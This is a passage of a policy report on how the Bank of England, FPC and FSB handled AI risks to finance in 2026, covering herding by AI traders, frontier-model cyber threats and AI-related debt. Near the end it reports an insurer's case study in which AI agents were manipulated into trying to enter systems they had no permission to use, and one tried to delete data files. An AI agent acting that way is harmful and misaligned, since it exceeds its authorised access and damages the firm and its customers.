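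In a letter dated 1 April, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026) rejected the description. She listed the Bank's surveys, roundtables and guidance, and reported the FPC's latest judgement that firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that threatened the financial system. The FPC had nevertheless asked the Bank and the FCA to do more work on AI agents in payments and markets.

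Breeden agreed with the MPs that stress tests were valuable but did not promise one devoted to AI trading. The Bank was studying a range of scenarios for AI investment and adoption to inform its wider stress tests, and was adding AI to its cyber and operational exercises. It was also working with unnamed "international counterparts" to simulate AI trading agents and find out when they would herd. The MPs and the Bank were partly arguing about what counts as action. The Bank had done a good deal of analysis by then but had no test results to show how AI traders would behave in a crisis.

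Breeden also wrote in the letter that the Bank had contributed to all three of the FSB's AI reports (2017, 2024 and 2025). This is better evidence of involvement than a seat in the Plenary, but it comes from the Bank itself and does not specify what the Bank contributed. She added that the PRA co-chaired the AI work of the International Association of Insurance Supervisors, which writes common standards for insurance. This is a clear case of British leadership, but she did not connect it with correlated markets.

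The Bank of England is working with Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, and the BIS Innovation Hub's centres in London and the eurozone on *Project Logos* (BIS, 2026), announced on 4 June. They are building an agent-based model, a simulated market in which many separate traders make decisions and respond to changing conditions. Some of its fund managers follow fixed rules, and others are language models. The researchers plan to compare how the two kinds interpret information, divide money between investments and respond to limits over time, and to identify what makes their decisions more or less alike.

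The BIS announced the project without results and listed it as ongoing. If the language models crowded into the same assets while the rule-followers did not, the experiment would support the FSB's theory and begin to fill the measurement gap the FSB found in 2025. Much would depend on the set-up, since ten copies of one model with identical instructions would probably agree more often than ten competing firms with different clients and risk limits.

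Project Logos is the best-documented British contribution to international work on this risk, because the BIS names the Bank as a partner. The BIS has not said which partner proposed Logos, but the idea has a history at the Bank. Hall called in 2024 for tests of trading systems in simulated markets with many agents, and Breeden proposed stress tests of interacting models later that year. The Bank had also run a stress test in several rounds so that financial firms could respond to each other's actions. Risk.net reported in *Bank of England mustering unit to model system-wide stresses* that a permanent team of roughly six to ten people would continue that work, starting with agent-based models.

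In *Agents of change*, a speech to central bankers in Sintra on 30 June, Breeden (2026) said that trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly. She suggested that the simulations could also test remedies. Designers might build public policy goals into an AI agent's objectives, or authorities might need a switch that limits or stops trading across a whole market if faulty models cause a collapse. Such a halt would differ from firms switching off their own systems together, which the FSB warned about. When firms withdraw individually, prices can keep falling with fewer buyers left, whereas a market-wide halt also stops the selling. When trading restarted, however, the same models might place the same orders again.

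Breeden also told the Sintra audience that existing rules "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents". In the Reuters report *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*, Seers took this as a sign that the Bank might move away from relying on rules that treat all technologies alike. Breeden was more tentative. She said that better governance and accountability "may be needed", but proposed no new rule.

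## Frontier AI, cyber attacks and the AI investment boom

Cyber attacks that use AI and losses from the AI investment boom, such as on loans to companies that build data centres, both rose up the international agenda in 2026. Either can harm a bank that has never bought an AI tool, whereas supplier concentration and correlated trading begin with financial firms' own use of AI. Andrew Bailey wrote to the G20 governments about both dangers that August as chair of the FSB.

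### How frontier models change a cyber attack

In April 2026 the American developer Anthropic announced that it was limiting its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations because of the model's hacking ability. These organisations were to use it to secure their software. Linklaters' *FSB seeks input on sound practices for responsible AI adoption* traces part of the growing worry about cyber security in finance to this announcement.

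The evidence for the worry is good but incomplete. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI reviewed the publicly available information. It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but could not tell how much better Mythos was at finding flaws in practice. In June Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

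Bailey wrote in his letter that frontier AI might alter the "speed, scale and economics of cyber risk", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks*.

Speed matters because attackers can use a published software fix to find the flaw it repairs, by comparing the old code with the new. Banks test a fix before they install it, since a faulty update can itself stop payments. Suppose a bank needs ten days to test and install a fix, and a skilled attacker needs thirty to write a working attack. The bank is protected twenty days before the attack is ready. If a model can write the attack in one day, the bank is unprotected for nine days.

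Criminals choose targets by whether an attack is likely to be profitable. If attacking a small lender takes £50,000 of expert labour and brings in £20,000 on average, they will leave small lenders alone. If an AI model cuts the cost to £2,000, small lenders become worth attacking, and there are far more of them than large banks. An attacker who has broken into one widely used program can often try the same method on hundreds of firms for little extra money. Those firms would then compete for the same few specialists to restore their systems.

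Defenders have the same AI tools as attackers. In its June consultation on AI in financial firms, the FSB noted that AI could make attacks easier, more frequent and more damaging while also improving firms' defences. Defenders may gain more in the long run, because software companies can run a frontier model on their own code before release and fix flaws before anyone outside sees them. In the meantime, many banks are vulnerable because they still depend on old systems that few people understand and that are risky to change.

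Roland (2026), in *AI models pose cyber risks that can threaten financial stability*, quotes Bailey as saying that the risks "will not respect national borders". An attack can cross borders through a shared supplier. If a cloud company is attacked, its customers in Frankfurt and São Paulo may lose service in the same hour. An attack can also spread through fear. If one bank's records are corrupted, other banks may sensibly stop exchanging payments with it, which leaves it short of cash, and depositors elsewhere may wonder whether their own bank runs the same software. Decisions about releasing AI models also have effects across borders. A company in California decides when the public can use its model, and a bank supervisor in Brazil has no say, though Brazilian banks face the consequences.

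### Borrowing and cross-investment

AI companies spend heavily on chips, buildings and electricity long before customers pay for the results. They cover the gap partly by borrowing and partly by taking money from one another. Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends $8 billion of it on the chip maker's products. The chip maker reports $8 billion of sales and the developer has a rich backer, but no outside customer has paid for anything yet. The chips are real, and the arrangement need not involve deception. But if the developer's customers never arrive, the chip maker loses a buyer and much of its investment at the same time. A lender that trusted each company because of its ties to the other will find that both loans depended on those customers.

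In its autumn 2026 statements, the FPC put the AI-related debt issued that year at about $450 billion. This figure does not show who holds the debt, which matters more for financial stability. If borrowers failed to repay a tenth of it, lenders would lose up to $45 billion. The loss would be painful but probably no worse if it were spread across pension funds and insurers in many countries. If it fell instead on a few investment funds that had borrowed heavily, they could be forced to sell whatever assets they could.

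People who never chose to invest in AI can still be exposed to the risk through share indices. For example, if AI companies made up 30% of an index's value and their shares fell by 40% while all others held steady, the index would fall by 12%. Investors who had borrowed to buy the index would lose more than 12% of their own money and might have to sell.

The losses can spread across borders. For example, a private credit fund, which lends directly to companies, might finance a data centre in Texas. A Dutch pension fund and a Japanese insurer might own most of the fund, and a British bank might lend to it. If the AI developer renting the data centre cancels its lease, the fund's loan loses value, the bank asks for more collateral, and the fund's owners may sell government bonds to raise cash.

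Nobody in that chain has to use AI. Jay Cooke & Company, the American bank whose collapse set off the panic of 1873, failed because of railway bonds, regardless of whether it used the railways itself. Lenders could lose money even if AI succeeds, for instance if newer chips make a data centre obsolete before its owner has repaid the loan.

This limits the value of the Bank's contributions to earlier FSB work. The UK AI survey asks firms how they use AI, so it would show no AI risk at a bank that uses no AI tools but has a large portfolio of data-centre loans. To measure that exposure, authorities need records of loans, bond holdings and borrowing by funds. The Bank had made a start with its work on AI investment scenarios, which Breeden had mentioned to MPs in April 2026.

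### Bailey's chairmanship and the August letter

Bailey became chair of the FSB on 1 July 2025 and wrote to the G20 ministers two weeks later. His priorities were better surveillance of risks, action on the main ones and a more effective FSB, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *New FSB Chair sets out priorities* (2025). The risks he named at the time included the growth of private finance and the use of stablecoins, which are digital tokens meant to hold a fixed value.

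Under the FSB's charter, the chair runs the meetings of the Plenary and the Steering Committee, oversees the secretariat and speaks for the organisation. In that role he owes his duty only to the FSB, not to the Bank. He cannot adopt a report without the Plenary's consensus or give orders to a government, a bank or an AI developer, but he influences the agenda and regularly meets finance ministers.

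In an October 2025 letter that the FSB published, Bailey discussed financial firms' adoption of AI, which he said brought innovation and efficiency but also amplified their dependence on suppliers, their cyber risks and their difficulty in governing models. His August 2026 letter was instead about what AI might do to the financial system from outside. Central Banking's *Bailey warns AI could crash global financial system* described the letter's focus on AI as a departure from his previous two, which had dealt with the Middle East conflict and private credit.

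Bailey's two-page letter is dated 28 August, and the FSB published it on 31 August as ministers gathered in Asheville, North Carolina. He argued that the conflict had pushed up energy prices and left markets open to a disorderly fall that could spread between countries. He also pointed to fragile government debt markets, weaknesses in private credit, and prices that looked stretched, especially for AI-related investments. Investors were borrowing more to buy shares, and he thought this, combined with high prices, a market dominated by a few companies and optimism about AI, could make a fall worse. Frontier models were a further complication, and the most immediate concern about them was their effect on cyber attacks.

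According to the FSB, Bailey asked governments to support the safe and responsible release and deployment of models "as a priority". He also wanted financial firms to be able to respond to attacks and recover from them, and to have resilient technology suppliers. The emphasis on recovery implies that some attacks will succeed. Bailey warned about the investment boom too, but the FSB's account of his letter includes no request about borrowing or share prices.

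His request about models is more unusual because it concerns companies that financial regulators do not oversee. Seers reported his view that many countries have no system for managing the deployment of advanced models. A finance minister can raise this with colleagues, but the authorities in the FSB mostly have powers over banks, insurers and markets. The FSB promised only to look at what it could do "within its mandate and expertise". It did not explain in its summary what a safe release would involve, which could range from giving banks early access to delaying a model.

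Bailey signed the letter as FSB chair, so it is not a Bank of England document, and the requests in it are his. The FSB published it with a press release that does not mention any approval by the Plenary. The FSB also promised to consider further steps. The $450 billion estimate and November's warning about common technologies and providers are the FPC's. Bailey's lecture in Zurich on 9 November gave his own views, and a speech does not commit the FPC or the FSB's members.

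The letter and the FPC's statements describe the same general danger but deal with different kinds of borrowing. In August, Bailey was concerned about investors who borrow to buy shares, while the FPC's figure covers debt issued in connection with AI. The two can reinforce each other, since a company whose share price has collapsed will struggle to refinance its bonds. Bailey chairs both the FPC and the FSB, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent observers would be.

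### The FSB's sound practices

On 10 June 2026, before the letter, the FSB had begun consulting on the FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). It contains 12 practices in three groups:

- Practices 1 to 4 concern the whole organisation. Boards should set a direction for AI, make named people responsible, keep records of its risks and revise all this as the technology changes.
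- Practices 5 to 10 follow a particular use of AI from choice to operation, covering its risks, the model, the data, how far anyone can explain the results, performance and human oversight.
- Practices 11 and 12 cover security and outside suppliers. Firms should include AI attacks in their cyber exercises, share information about threats, and plan for concentration in the supply chain and for a supplier's failure.

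The FSB called this a "menu" from which firms could choose. The menu set no international standard, and firms still had to obey local law. Large, interconnected institutions and critical uses might need stronger measures than a small firm with a minor tool. The FSB also pointed out that refusing to adopt AI carries risks, since a bank without it may be worse at catching fraud.

The FSB said it had not developed the practices to address the recent risks of frontier models, although some would help. A footnote in the consultation mentions models that can find flaws and write working attacks by themselves, and the eleventh practice would have firms rehearse for such attacks. But all 12 practices are advice to firms about their own AI, so a bank that followed them could still make large losses on data-centre loans.

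Other authorities led this work, and the Bank's part in it is hard to see. The United States, which held the G20 presidency in 2026, asked for the work. Michelle Bowman, the US Federal Reserve's Vice Chair for Supervision, chairs the FSB committee responsible for it, which Bailey led before he became FSB chair. Ho Hern Shin, a deputy managing director of the Monetary Authority of Singapore, leads the committee's workstream on AI. Bowman said members had collaborated significantly to produce the consultation on an "accelerated timeframe".

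In a July speech, Bowman argued that low-risk AI should face lighter regulation and said she was working with regulators abroad to emphasise innovation (Campbell, 2026, *Bowman*). The FSB's advice to match controls to risk fits that view well, but it also fits what most bank supervisors have believed for years. The resemblance therefore doesn't prove that either American or British influence shaped the advice.

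Britain's traceable contribution is evidence. The FSB cites a 2024 speech by Breeden, along with several other sources, on the benefits of AI. It also refers readers to the 2024 UK AI survey when it reports that international banks, large trading firms and asset managers, and payment companies were relatively advanced users. The survey can help support that comparison, but not the FSB's nearby remark that adoption seemed to have accelerated since the 2024 report, because the survey and that report came out a week apart.

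The consultation closed on 22 July. The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA, 2026), which represents large banks and securities firms, welcomed the practices. It asked the FSB to keep them proportionate and based on principles, and not to turn them into prescriptive rules.

The industry has a good case. A detailed rule about language models written in 2024 would have been little help with AI agents, and the controls that suit a lending model would be absurd for a tool that summarises meetings. The drawback is that two banks could choose very different practices from the menu and both claim to follow it. The practices may also be less voluntary than they appear. Linklaters said supervisors might judge banks against them, in which case a bank that ignored them might have to explain why.

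Better Markets, an American group that campaigns for tougher financial regulation, broadly agreed with the FSB's account of benefits and risks. Its *Response to Consultation* called the list of risks comprehensive "at the level of the individual institution". This qualification matters because a firm will not learn from good internal governance how many of its competitors depend on the same model.

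The final report, published on 15 October 2026, still had 12 voluntary practices. The FSB had added material on AI agents, documentation, transparency and outside suppliers, according to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026). In one of its case studies, a large life insurer tested some agents and found that people could manipulate them into trying to enter systems they had no permission to use, and one tried to delete data files.

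DIGIT's list of revisions does not include frontier models' ability to attack banks. *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins* (Basar, 2026) reports that Bailey mentioned AI risks again in his October letter to the G20, and that the FSB expects safe adoption to remain an important part of its agenda in 2027. The other October documents in the FSB's *Reports to the G20* deal with stablecoins, failing banks, and modernising regulation and following through on it. None is devoted to the safe release of models, which Bailey had asked governments in August to prioritise.
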